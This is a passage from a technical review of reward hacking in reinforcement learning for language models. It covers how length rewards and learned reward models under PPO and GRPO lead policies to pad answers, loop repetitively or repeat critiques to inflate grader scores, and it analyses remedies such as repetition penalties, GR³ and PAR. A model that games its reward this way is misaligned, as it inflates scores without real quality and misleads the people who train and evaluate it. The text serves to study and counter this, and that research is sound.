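The reward was meant to favour efficient solutions and to encourage the model to keep thinking when it would otherwise get the answer wrong. At first, length and training accuracy were steadier than with the plain reward, and benchmark results improved. With further training, the model began to repeat itself, and the word "alternatively" became rarer in its answers. Yeo and colleagues had used this word as a sign that the model was trying another approach, so the decline suggests that the additional text contained few new ideas. It is a crude indicator, however, and they don't report a repetition rate.

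### Why low accuracy increases the pressure

The formula shows why hard questions are the most vulnerable. Suppose that padding leaves the probability of a correct answer, $p$, unchanged. Stretching an answer from almost nothing to just under the limit gains 10 points if the answer is wrong and loses 1 point if it is correct, so the expected gain is

$$10(1-p) - p = 10 - 11p$$

On a question that the model gets right half the time, padding can raise the expected reward by up to 4.5 points. On one that it gets right 10% of the time, padding can raise it by up to 8.9 points, more than four times the best possible reward for a correct solution. Padding lowers the expected reward only if $p$, the probability of a correct answer, is above 10/11, or about 91%. Yeo and colleagues observed the same pattern in training. When accuracy was low, the cosine reward pushed length up more strongly, the model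 repeated itself more, and a stronger penalty was needed to stop the repetition.

A model rewarded for long answers can add new reasoning, as the researchers intended, but it needs another approach to do this, and on a hard question it may not have one. It can repeat a passage without a new approach, and after two copies a third is usually very likely. These loops already appear in some of the model's samples, so reinforcement learning can make them more common.

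Copying is also safe because the rule checks only the final answer. Repeating a paragraph doesn't change that answer, whereas a new calculation might introduce an error.

As with other padding, the KL penalty does little to prevent repetition, because the starting model would also continue a loop once it was in one. Suppose the starting model gives each copied token a probability of 95% and the trained policy gives it 99%. With the KL coefficient of 0.01 that Yeo and colleagues used, the penalty for 1,000 copied tokens is about 0.4 points. Halfway to the length limit, those tokens improve the reward for a wrong answer by about 1.1 points, so a loop could raise the reward even after the penalty. The probabilities in this example are invented, and the researchers did not test why the model repeated itself instead of adding other filler.

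### Penalising repeated n-grams

To counter this, Yeo and colleagues added a penalty for exact repetition. If a run of 40 consecutive tokens has already occurred in the answer, each token in the repeat receives −0.05. A token that falls in several repeated runs is penalised only once, so copying a 40-token sentence once lowers the reward by 2 points, and copying a 1,000-token passage lowers it by 50.

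Applied to the whole answer at once, a penalty that large would also discourage the sound reasoning before the loop. The researchers therefore gave each type of reward its own discount factor, which sets how much a token's advantage depends on rewards that come later:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l}\sum_{m}\gamma_m^{\,l}\, r_{m,t+l} - V(s_t)$$

The index $m$ runs over the types of reward. In the main experiment, the discount factor was 1 for the cosine reward and 0.99 for the repetition penalty. A token 100 places before a repeated token therefore receives 37% of that token's penalty, and one 500 places before it receives less than 1%. Standard GRPO and RLOO cannot target particular tokens in this way, because they give every token in an answer the same advantage. GRPO's original loss also weakens the penalty on long repetitive answers.

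The researchers compared two runs with the cosine reward, one with the repetition penalty and one without. Both made eight passes through the problems and sampled 16 answers per problem. The run with the penalty produced shorter answers and did better on the benchmarks. Since legitimate reasoning rarely contains the same 40 tokens twice, the shorter answers suggest that copied text made up a substantial part of the longer ones. Both runs used PPO with a critic and didn't compute the baseline by comparing the 16 answers, so the experiment cannot show whether a group baseline would have helped.

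Smaller runs, with four passes and four answers per problem, tested how local the penalty should be. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the cosine reward's discount fixed at 1.

| Discount on repetition penalty | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro (1,000 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 (no discount) | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
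| 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |

Yeo and colleagues conclude that the repetition penalty works best with a discount. A discount factor of 0.999 improved three of the four results, but 0.99, the value in the main experiment, did worse than no discount on every benchmark except MATH-500. The case for a very local penalty is therefore weaker than their general conclusion implies.

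The length of the repeated runs being penalised also matters. *HAPO* (2025), which trains models to reason concisely, tried a penalty based on the share of tokens in repeated three-token runs. Answers became shorter, but accuracy fell by roughly 5%, 8% and 9% on three mathematics benchmarks. The researchers suspect that the penalty was too strong and suggest using longer runs and a smaller weight. That seems plausible, since expressions such as "x + 3" have to appear many times in a derivation.

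A repetition penalty does not remove the incentive to write more. In one variant by Yeo and colleagues, the reward for a correct answer rose from zero at length zero to as much as 10 points near the length limit. Answer length grew explosively despite the 40-token penalty. A model can also avoid the penalty by changing a word or two in each copy, because only exact repeats count.

### When the reward peaks at half the maximum length

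*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* describes an experiment that also rewarded length, apparently with much less repetition. It used GRPO with eight answers per problem, mainly on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math. The reward never checked whether an answer was correct. An answer earned one point for putting a valid mathematical expression in a box at the end, plus a length reward:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1-\left(1-\dfrac{x}{p}\right)^2 & 0\le x\le p\\[2ex] 1-2\left(\dfrac{x-p}{1-p}\right)^2 & p<x\le 1\end{cases}$$

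Here $x$ is the answer's length as a fraction of the maximum, and $p$ is the value of $x$ at which the reward peaks, not the $p$ in the calculation above. With the default $p = 0.5$, the length reward rises from 0 for an empty answer to 1 at half the maximum length, then falls to −1 at the maximum. An answer in the wrong format gets at most 0, whatever its length. Average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 36.6% to 56.8%, compared with 53.0% for GRPO with a correctness reward.

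The researchers tracked the longest repeated substring as a share of the answer's length. This ratio started high, fell sharply within about 15 steps and stayed low. They take this as evidence that their reward reduces repetition, but the ratio also started high and fell in the same way in the run with the correctness reward. According to the paper, the early repetition was mostly a formatting fault in which the model repeatedly wrote the command for a boxed answer. Learning the format would remove this with or without a length reward. The later part of the curve is more informative, because average length grew again between steps 30 and 100 while the ratio stayed low. Copied passages therefore probably did not account for most of that growth.

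The most likely reason for the difference from the PPO experiment is the shape of the reward. Padding raises the format-and-length reward only up to half the maximum length, and lowers it after that. Under the cosine reward, padding a wrong answer raises its score almost up to the limit. The GRPO study also tried a reward that combined correctness with a term proportional to length. Answers quickly became longer, and 52.9% of them had hit the limit by step 54. Moving the peak of the format-and-length reward to the maximum length had a similar effect. The study reports no repetition ratio for these runs, but they show that GRPO's group baseline doesn't restrain length when longer answers always score higher.

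GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which may even strengthen a weak length reward. If all eight answers to a problem have the right format, their scores differ only by length, so small differences in length lead to full-sized updates towards whatever length earns the highest reward.

The shape alone can't be credited, because the runs also differed in other ways. The PPO runs sampled about 960,000 answers (7,500 problems, 16 answers each, eight passes), while the GRPO run sampled about 102,000 over 100 steps of 128 problems each. Yeo and colleagues saw repetition only after substantial training, so the GRPO run might have been too short to show it. Its answers were also limited to 3,072 tokens, which left less room for loops, and its starting model had not been fine-tuned on long solutions with frequent rechecking.

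The GRPO study's average could also hide repetition on hard questions. One sample question, about two dog walkers, asks for a number of dogs other than zero. The model wrongly assumes that the ratio of their pay stays at its original value, and its equation gives zero. It then says it will solve the problem again step by step, but repeats the same equations and gets zero several more times. The paper acknowledges that such answers may exploit the length reward through redundancy. The model could not solve this question, and its repetition matches the behaviour that Yeo and colleagues describe.

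### A judge that repeated its critiques

Repetition can increase the reward even if the reward formula contains no term for length. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, used GRPO to train a judge that writes a critique of two answers and then picks the better one. The judge received an outcome reward for picking the answer that people preferred and a process reward for writing a critique whose main points matched a human critique. GPT-5-mini judged the match. For examples without a human critique, a second learned model predicted the process reward.

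Their first measure of similarity was recall, the share of the human's points that the judge had covered. The judge learned to write an excessive number of criticisms, since extra ones cost nothing. The researchers then changed to the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the judge's points that match the human's:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

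This should penalise irrelevant criticisms. Late in long training runs, however, the judge began to repeat its critiques. Its outputs became very long and its process reward rose, while its outcome reward fell.

The paper doesn't explain how the repeats raised the score, but one possibility is that the grader counted every copy of a matching point. Suppose the human made two points and the judge made three, one of which matches. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4, below the threshold of 0.5 for the process reward. If the judge states the matching point four more times and each copy counts, precision rises to 5/7 and F1 to 0.59, so the critique earns the reward without any new content.

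To fix this, the researchers told the grader to check first whether the critique repeated the same arguments. Unlike the 40-token penalty, this check could also catch reworded repeats. They do not report how often critiques repeated arguments before or after the change. The training used GRPO, and its group baseline did not prevent the repetition.

### Repetition under learned reward models

None of these experiments measures how much repetition a standard RLHF reward model causes. No published study seems to compare repetition rates before and after PPO, RLOO or GRPO training on a reward model learned from preferences.

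*HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) describes PPO with a reward model trained on human preferences. The developers added unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of unwanted text, and state that it effectively reduced repetition. Repetition was evidently serious enough to need a remedy, but the report doesn't establish that the reward model caused it.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, studied reinforcement learning with reward models that score the steps of a mathematical solution. With existing models of this kind, the reward kept rising while accuracy declined. The paper's analysis of reward hacking includes an n-gram repeat score. The results may not carry over to a reward model trained on preferences, because these models were trained on correctness labels for solutions and their steps.

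*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that the n-gram repetition score of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, rose from 11.5 to 13.6 after training with a reward based on written grading criteria. A method combining pairwise rewards with a training curriculum lowered the score to 7.5.

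## GRPO with a learned reward model doubles answer length

In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train two chat models with a learned reward model. On a test of difficult user requests, the larger model's answers grew from an average of 1,171 tokens to 2,343. The algebra of the group baseline explains why the answers grew even though GRPO compared each training answer's score with the scores of seven other answers to the same prompt.

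### What the baseline cancels

Suppose a reward model's score is the answer's quality $q$ plus a bonus $b$ for each token of its length $\ell$:

$$r_i = q_i + b\,\ell_i$$

Subtracting the group's mean score leaves

$$r_i - \bar r = (q_i - \bar q) + b\,(\ell_i - \bar\ell)$$

GRPO scores each answer relative to the others for the same prompt, so a reward model's bonus for length favors answers that are longer than the rest, and training still makes long answers more likely.

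The average update does not change direction either. The distance from the group mean is $(K-1)/K$ times the RLOO advantage, whose baseline contains only the other answers' scores and therefore cancels in expectation. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\big] = \frac{K-1}{K}\,\nabla_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[q] + b\,\mathbb{E}[\ell]\big)$$

With eight answers the factor is 7/8, and it shrinks the push towards quality and the push towards length equally. Sampling more answers doesn't reduce the length bias. It gives a less noisy estimate of the same gradient, so the policy follows the bias more steadily.

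GRPO then divides by the standard deviation. Take four answers of equal quality, with lengths from 100 to 400 tokens, and compare a bonus of 0.5 per 100 tokens with one of 0.05:

| Length | Bonus (0.5) | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage | Bonus (0.05) | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | −1.00 | −1.34 | 0.05 | −0.10 | −1.34 |
| 200 | 1.0 | −0.33 | −0.45 | 0.10 | −0.03 | −0.45 |
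| 300 | 1.5 | +0.33 | +0.45 | 0.15 | +0.03 | +0.45 |
| 400 | 2.0 | +1.00 | +1.34 | 0.20 | +0.10 | +1.34 |

The weaker bonus shrinks the standard deviation from 0.559 to 0.056, and dividing by this smaller number restores the advantages to their original size. Removing nine tenths of this reward model's length bias would not change GRPO's updates for this group.

Normalisation within a group limits the size of a single update, but not the total change from many updates in the same direction. *ERPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for reasoning models, argues that such normalisation prevents reward hacking because the advantages in a group sum to zero, so one part of the group can gain only what another part loses. The argument concerns bonuses for uncertain tokens, but it would also apply to length if sound. In the table, however, the GRPO advantages sum to zero and still make the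 400-token answer more likely and the 100-token answer less likely. The next group then comes from a policy that writes longer answers, and that group's average reward becomes the new baseline.

A short formula gives the pressure on length in any group:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_i A_i^{\mathrm{GRPO}}\,\ell_i = \rho\, s_\ell$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between score and length within the group, and $s_\ell$ is the standard deviation of the lengths. If an update multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\eta A_i}$, with $\eta$ small, the group's average length rises by about $\eta\rho s_\ell$, so the size of the bonus affects this increase only by changing $\rho$.

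Even a weak correlation between reward and length can make answers much longer over many training steps. Fein and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.13 among answers to the same prompt for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. With a spread of 200 tokens and $\eta = 0.05$, both invented values, average length would rise by 1.3 tokens per step, or about 520 tokens over 400 steps if nothing else changed.

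*Cliff* (2026) derives the corresponding result for rewards that check correctness. On balance, GRPO pushes answers to be longer exactly when the correct answers in a group are longer than the incorrect ones. The extra length can be justified in that case. With a learned reward model, the score replaces correctness, and it can rise with length even when quality does not.

### When answers are almost equally good

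A small length bonus has little influence on scores when answers differ clearly in quality. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 0.5 within the group and is unrelated to length. With the lengths in the table and the weaker bonus, the correlation between score and length is 0.11. If the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.05, the correlation rises to 0.75. Length could therefore gain influence during training as the policy's answers to a prompt become more alike in quality.

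*Pref-GRPO* describes the same effect in image generation and calls it an illusory advantage. When a reward model scores several images almost equally, normalisation turns the noise in those scores into large updates. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reports a related problem when the reward adds up several scores. GRPO tends to optimise the score that varies most within a group and neglect the rest. In one translation experiment, the model raised a readability score by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually stopped writing in Japanese.

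The division also makes the KL penalty less effective at restraining a slight bias. GRPO usually applies the penalty in the loss, after normalising the reward. Dividing the reward by its standard deviation $\sigma_r$ is then equivalent to lowering the KL coefficient from $\beta$ to $\beta\sigma_r$, apart from the overall size of the update. In the table, the bonus and the effective coefficient both fall by a factor of ten, so the penalty restrains the weak bias no better than the strong one. Under RLOO, which subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, the penalty would restrain a weaker bonus more.

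Scaling down the whole reward does not solve length gaming. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* that, without a KL penalty, the usual optimiser, AdamW, largely cancels such scaling because it divides each update by a running measure of the gradient's size. This happens even in methods that skip the division by the standard deviation. With a KL penalty, scaling does matter, but it weakens the reward for quality as much as the reward for length.

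Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, tested the effect of the division directly, although with a reward that favoured short answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved school mathematics problems for this reward:

$$r = \text{correct} - \lambda\cdot\min\!\left(\frac{\text{characters}}{512},\,1\right)$$

A correct answer earns one point and a wrong one zero. If every answer in a group is wrong, their rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels $\lambda$, as it cancelled the bonus above. In four 40-step runs of plain GRPO, accuracy fell from about 72% to an average of 8%, and the answers shrank to a few tokens. Single runs at $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$ also collapsed.

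When Yu removed the division by the standard deviation and kept everything else the same, accuracy stayed at 72%. The difference was similarly large for a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems, which scored 0% with the division and 67.5% without it. Yu's arithmetic explains why removing the division helps. In a group of wrong answers with rewards from −0.30 to −0.05, normalised advantages reach about ±1.4, as large as in a group with real differences in correctness. Without the division, the advantages reach ±0.12, compared with ±0.7 in a group that mixes right and wrong answers.

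The runs without the division were not repeated, but the result was the same at two model sizes, which makes chance a less likely explanation. In another single run, Yu reversed the length term so that the longest wrong answers scored best, and accuracy held at 73.6%. But accuracy is a poor test for padding, because a padded answer can still end in the right number. The experiment shows that the division can magnify a small length term, but it doesn't show how much longer answers become when that term rewards length.

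### When every answer has the same fault

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which cancels any bonus or penalty that all the answers in the group share. If a reward model adds one point for opening with praise and all eight answers do so, the point gives none of them an advantage or disadvantage. Training can't favor a plain opening, even if it would be better, until the policy writes one.

Mukherjee describes an extreme case in a blog post, *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*. The task was to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters, and the reward was minus the distance from that length:

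$$r = -\,|20 - \text{characters}|$$

Before the run had covered 1% of the data, the model was filling its 256-token limit with random numbers. Every answer was equally long and received a reward of about −236, so every advantage was zero and the model stopped learning from the reward. Only the KL penalty still affected training. It pulled the model back towards its starting distribution but did not get it to do the task again.

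The long answers earned very low rewards, so this was not length gaming. The post doesn't establish why the model moved towards them, but it shows how GRPO can get stuck there. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so if every answer gets −236, all the advantages are zero. A critic could also learn to predict −236, but until it did, its predictions would be too high, and the resulting negative advantages would push the policy away from these answers.

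Groups with identical scores are common when answers are scored only as right or wrong. *PAPO* (2026) reports that the share of answers with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% while Qwen2.5-7B trained on such a reward. As the model improved, all its answers to a question were correct more often. Ties are rarer when a judge scores open-ended answers against a list of criteria. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), which trains models to answer medical questions, 2.8% of groups tied exactly in the first pass through the data and 7.7% in the third. Most of these ties were at the maximum score.

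A learned reward model returns a score with many decimal places, so two different answers almost never tie. Eight equally good answers therefore receive slightly different scores, and GRPO magnifies the differences. If even part of these differences comes from the reward model favouring length, the update pushes the policy towards longer answers. This can't happen with a right-or-wrong reward when all eight answers are correct, because they receive the same score and produce no update, however much their lengths differ.

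### Answer length in two chat models

Li, Lou and colleagues started from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, without their separate reasoning stage. The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, from a recent family whose scores depend much less on length than those of 2023 reward models. The reward was already centred on a reference answer, since it was the sigmoid of the answer's score minus the reference's score. Training lasted 400 steps, with eight answers per prompt, a limit of 4,096 tokens and a KL coefficient of 0.001.

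They tested the models on AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests. The AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled win rates, while the Arena-Hard scores are not corrected for length. The table gives each score with the average number of tokens in brackets. GR³, their remedy, changes the reward.

| Model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6 (1,139) | 40.1 (737) |
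| with GRPO | 85.8 (2,374) | 33.9 (1,993) |
| with GR³ | 85.9 (1,377) | 44.1 (859) |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2 (1,171) | 50.2 (778) |
| with GRPO | 90.6 (2,343) | 53.5 (1,670) |
| with GR³ | 92.8 (1,178) | 55.8 (765) |

Under GRPO, answers at least doubled in length on both tests and were still getting longer when training ended. Li, Lou and colleagues call this severe reward hacking. The 4B model's AlpacaEval results fit that description well, since its answers became 2.7 times as long while its length-controlled win rate fell by 6.2 points. For the 8B model, that win rate rose by 3.3 points, so at least some of its training gain probably reflects better answers.

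The rise in Arena-Hard scores doesn't by itself show that the answers improved, because the judge may favour long answers. With GR³, however, the 4B model matched its GRPO score using about 1,000 fewer tokens per answer, and the 8B model scored slightly higher with half the tokens. A judge biased towards length would have favoured the GRPO versions, so most of their added text was unnecessary for these scores, whether or not the judge has that bias.

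The team that designed GR³ produced these results and reports one figure per model and test, with no margin of error and no human ratings. The gaps in length are too large for these limitations to matter much, but a two-point difference between GRPO and GR³ could be chance.

GRPO doesn't lengthen answers under every reward. In the same paper, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model was trained with GRPO on mathematics, with a reward for correct results. Its solutions became shorter on the hard AIME 2024 problems, from 13,213 tokens to 11,079, and longer on the easier MATH-500 set, from 3,994 to 5,006. The base models and length limits differ from those in the chat experiment, so this isn't a controlled comparison. The result fits the derivation, in which whether answers get longer or shorter depends on how length correlates with the reward.

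Li, Lou and colleagues did not measure repetition, but they print one sample from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on mathematics. The model was asked which way a skater faces after spinning 2,250 degrees to the right from north. It finds the remainder of 90 degrees early on, but then divides 2,250 by 360 again, reconsiders which way is right, returns to east several times and never presents a final answer. The GR³ model checks its result once and answers east. The researchers chose this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such loops were.

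### A second case, with human ratings

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, changed the reward and kept GRPO the same. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on nearly 30,000 open-ended prompts, with four answers per prompt and a limit of 1,024 tokens. The instructions asked the model to be concise.

One of the four rewards, GRM-Llama-3B, was a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on preference pairs. Another, PrefBERT, was a much smaller model that compares an answer with a reference answer and predicts a human rating from 1 to 5. The other two, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, were older formulas for similarity to the reference. ROUGE-L counts shared word sequences, and BERTScore compares meanings. The ratings in the table run from 1 to 5, and repetition is the share of two-word sequences that are repeated.

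| Reward | Words per answer | Repetition | GPT-4's rating | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 194 | 4.69% | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| GRM-Llama-3B | 710 | 4.18% | 3.99 | 2.55 |
| PrefBERT | 258 | 4.34% | 3.98 | 3.36 |
| BERTScore | 180 | 4.55% | 3.49 | 3.23 |
| ROUGE-L | 182 | 8.59% | 3.37 | 3.31 |

With the preference-trained reward model, the policy was writing up to the token limit by step 60, and its reward levelled off there. GPT-4 rated the long answers well above the starting model's, but people rated them well below. This fits the definition of length gaming used here, and it would have looked like progress if only an automatic judge had been used.

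The group baseline was the same in all four runs, so it can't explain why one reward led to 710 words and another to 258. The preference-trained reward model had no explicit length requirement, but it evidently scored longer answers higher. On one prompt that asked for 66 words, it gave a 688-word answer 0.37 and a 58-word answer 0.22, while the human ratings were 1 and 4, respectively.

The human ratings have weaknesses. The raters were four of the researchers who designed PrefBERT, and they covered only 150 prompts. They couldn't see the models' names, but a 700-word answer is easy to recognise. Many long answers must also have been cut off at the limit, and raters may have marked them down for being incomplete rather than long. The human win rates can't settle this because they seem inconsistent, with the overall figure for the GRM-Llama-3B policy higher than its figure on any of the three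 datasets.

The repetition column gives before-and-after measurements for a preference-trained reward model, which are hard to find. Repeated word pairs became slightly rarer even though the answers were 3.7 times as long, and longer texts normally contain more repeats. The policy evidently didn't reach the limit by copying phrases, but it could have repeated its arguments in new words, which this measure would miss. With ROUGE-L, repetition nearly doubled while the answers became shorter, so repetition and length gaming can occur separately.

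*ConRub-Med* is a milder example of the same dependence on the reward. When its judge only gave credit for criteria an answer met, a longer answer could score higher by mentioning more things, some of them unsupported. Training rewards were higher under this rule than under one that also subtracted points for incorrect content (about 0.79 compared with 0.75), but the average medical test score was lower (49.3 compared with 51.5). The version with deductions also wrote the shortest answers of those compared.

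### Rescaling the reward instead of subtracting a penalty

The remedy that Li, Lou and colleagues propose, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), leaves the reward model alone and divides its reward by a factor that grows with length:

$$\hat R_i = R_i\,S_i, \qquad S_i = \frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell_i/\bar\ell}$$

An answer of average length keeps $1/(1+\alpha)$ of its reward. With $\alpha = 0.33$, the value used in the mathematics experiments, the average answer keeps 75% and an answer twice as long keeps 60%, so the longer answer needs an original reward about 25% higher to end up equal.

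The usual alternative adds a length term, $\hat R = R + \lambda S$, where $S$ is higher for shorter answers. Their first proposition shows what remains after subtracting the group mean:

$$\hat R - \mathbb{E}[\hat R] = (R-\mu_R) + \lambda\,(S-\mu_S)$$

Here $\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$ are the group's means. The length term has the fixed weight $\lambda$, whether the answers are good or useless. A policy can raise its reward by writing less even when it can't improve its answers. The second proposition gives the corresponding result for the product:

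$$RS - \mathbb{E}[RS] = R\,(S-\mu_S) + \mu_S\,(R-\mu_R) - \mathrm{Cov}(R,S)$$

When the length term is multiplied by the reward instead of subtracted from it, a group whose answers all earn zero does not push the model towards shorter answers. Such groups caused the collapse in Yu's experiment, because the subtracted penalty was the only difference in reward between their wrong answers.

Rescaling rewards and subtracting a length penalty can also favour different answers when the rewards are non-zero. Suppose an answer of average length earns 0.10 and one twice as long earns 0.13. Rescaling with $\alpha = 0.33$ gives them 0.075 and 0.078, so the longer answer still scores higher. If the rewards are 0.80 and 0.83, they become 0.60 and 0.50, and the shorter answer scores higher. Subtracting a penalty of 0.1 for each multiple of the average length favours the shorter answer in both cases.

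Li, Lou and colleagues tried several values of $\lambda$, and subtracting the penalty always shortened answers rapidly and lowered the task reward. The penalty from Kimi k1.5 made training collapse in their setup. They also tried penalizing length only when the reward exceeded a threshold. In the chat experiment, every threshold produced lower rewards than plain GRPO and shorter answers than the starting model's.

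The case for multiplication is weaker than the propositions suggest when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If all answers in a group earn the same non-zero reward, that reward multiplies every $S_i$ and the division cancels it. Training then favours brevity as strongly in a group of equally poor answers, all with a reward of 0.05, as in a group of equally good ones. Multiplication fully protects poor answers from this pressure only when their reward is exactly zero, or when their rewards differ enough for quality to outweigh length.

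It also needs rewards that are never negative. If two answers both score −4, dividing the shorter one's score by 1.33 gives −3.0 and dividing the longer one's by 1.66 gives −2.4, so the longer answer would get the higher reward. The sigmoid avoids this by keeping all rewards between 0 and 1.

Both designs penalize some good answers. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example in which adding a length penalty to GRPO changes a correct answer's advantage from 1 to −0.17, so training discourages it. Li, Lou and colleagues prove that under GR³, if nearly all answers in a group earn the top reward, those longer than average get negative advantages, however small $\alpha$ is. With equal rewards and a tiny $\alpha$, the advantages of the four answers in the first table reverse sign, ranging from +1.34 for the 100-token answer to −1.34 for the 400-token answer.

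They therefore settle for protecting a typical good answer. One with the group's highest reward and average length should not fall below the group's mean:

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{1+\alpha} \ge \mu_{\hat R}$$

They run a short trial at the start of training to find the largest $\alpha$ that meets this condition in nearly all cases, for example 99.9%. They also discard groups in which every answer earns the top reward. In those groups, the condition fails unless all the answers are the same length. This is because $1/(1+\alpha z)$ is a convex function of relative length $z$, so when lengths differ, the mean of the rescaled rewards is higher than the rescaled reward at the mean length.

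For chat, $\alpha$ was 0.00133, so doubling an answer's length from the average reduces its reward by about 0.13%. This small penalty can matter because the sigmoid flattens out near 1. An answer 6 points ahead of the reference gets 0.9975 and one 6.5 points ahead gets 0.9985, a difference of 0.1%, which is less than the penalty. Near the reference answer's own score, the same half-point raises the reward by about 0.12, and the penalty is negligible. This may be why answer length under GR³ first rose and then fell, as the policy moved further ahead of the reference. Li, Lou and colleagues give a broader explanation, that the method first improves answers and then shortens them.

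By the end of training, the 8B model scored 92.8 on Arena-Hard, and its answers there averaged 1,178 tokens, seven more than before training. The rescaling sets no target length, and if all eight answers doubled in length, every $S_i$ would stay the same. At each training step, GR³ favours the shorter answers within each group, which counteracts the reward model's tendency to favour longer ones.

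On the mathematics tests, GR³ generally matched or beat GRPO with far fewer tokens. The 7B model solved 60.1% of the AIME 2024 problems using 7,923 tokens with GR³, compared with 57.1% using 11,079 tokens with GRPO. On the LiveCodeBench coding test, the same model scored slightly lower with GR³ than with GRPO (41.6 against 42.4), so the claim that shortening answers doesn't reduce performance is only approximately true.

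### The missing comparison with PPO

Li, Lou and colleagues did not run PPO, so their experiment can't show whether a critic would have led to more or less growth. The derivation suggests that changing the baseline alone should make little difference on average. Dividing by the standard deviation could matter, as could the way the loss averages over tokens.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) used PPO with the same Skywork reward model to train Qwen3-4B-Base in *Where and What to Reward?*. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 4.3% to 61.2%, although answers in runs with this reward model got longer as the training prompts became more open-ended. The same measure fell for the 4B model trained with GRPO. PPO looks much better here, and it had no KL penalty to limit how far the policy moved from the reference model.

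But the PPO run began with a model that had not yet been trained to chat, used different training prompts and lasted 60 iterations instead of 400 steps. It also used the reward model's score without the sigmoid and sampled one answer per prompt. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap.

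## Training algorithms compared on the same reward model

Testing whether GRPO leads to more length gaming than PPO would require training the same starting model on the same reward model with each algorithm and comparing the answers. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) come closest to this in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They trained four base models with PPO, A2C and GRPO, using one reward model for each base model. On three of the four, GRPO failed less badly than PPO. But the learning rates differed between algorithms, and the paper gives answer lengths only for a separate set of PPO runs. Two other papers compare algorithms on length, and neither finds a clear difference.

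### Rewarding the lead over a reference answer

Most of Fu and colleagues' paper is about reshaping the reward model's score before training uses it. Their own method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares the score with the scores of reference answers, which the starting model wrote to the same prompt:

$$r_{\mathrm{RL}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}}^{m})\big)$$

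Under the Bradley-Terry model, each term is the reward model's estimate of the probability that annotators would prefer the new answer to that reference answer. The researchers used ten reference answers per prompt by default, but one worked about as well.

PAR isn't a pairwise reward in the sense used here, because the reward model still scores every answer alone. Subtracting the reference score would not change the average update either, since it is just another baseline. The sigmoid makes the difference. Suppose that padding an answer adds half a point to its score:

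| Lead over the reference before padding | PAR reward | Gain from padding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.500 | +0.122 |
| 2 points | 0.881 | +0.043 |
| 4 points | 0.982 | +0.007 |

Early in training, when the policy's scores are still close to the starting model's, padding raises the reward substantially. Once the policy scores far above the starting model, padding and real improvements both add almost nothing to the reward. PAR therefore limits how much the policy can gain from any high score, but doesn't correct length bias.

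This is sensible if high scores are the least reliable, and Fu and colleagues found some evidence that they are. The reward model's preference for the policy's answers, expressed as a probability, tracked an independent judge's win rate up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points of reward. Above that, it tracked the win rate less closely.

### What plain PPO did to answer length

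The first part of the study used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, on about 33,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. The researchers compared PAR with plain PPO and seven other remedies:

- WARM averages the weights of five reward models.
- ODIN, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues introduced in *ODIN* (2024), discards a separate score for length.
- Reg adds a regularisation term when training the reward model.
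- Mean-std subtracts a running mean from the score and divides by a running standard deviation.
- Clip cuts off scores more than one standard deviation from the running mean.
- Min-max rescales scores to lie between the lowest and the highest so far.
- LSC takes the logarithm of a sigmoid, centred on a high-scoring reference.

The next table gives results on AlpacaEval, with DeepSeek-V3 as judge and the starting model as opponent. The paper doesn't give the unit of length, but AlpacaEval normally measures length in characters. MT-Bench tests models on two-turn conversations, with scores up to 10.

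| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Plain PPO | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| WARM | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 3,672 | 1.36 |
| Reg | 0.0% | 1,868 | 1.45 |
| Mean-std | 0.0% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
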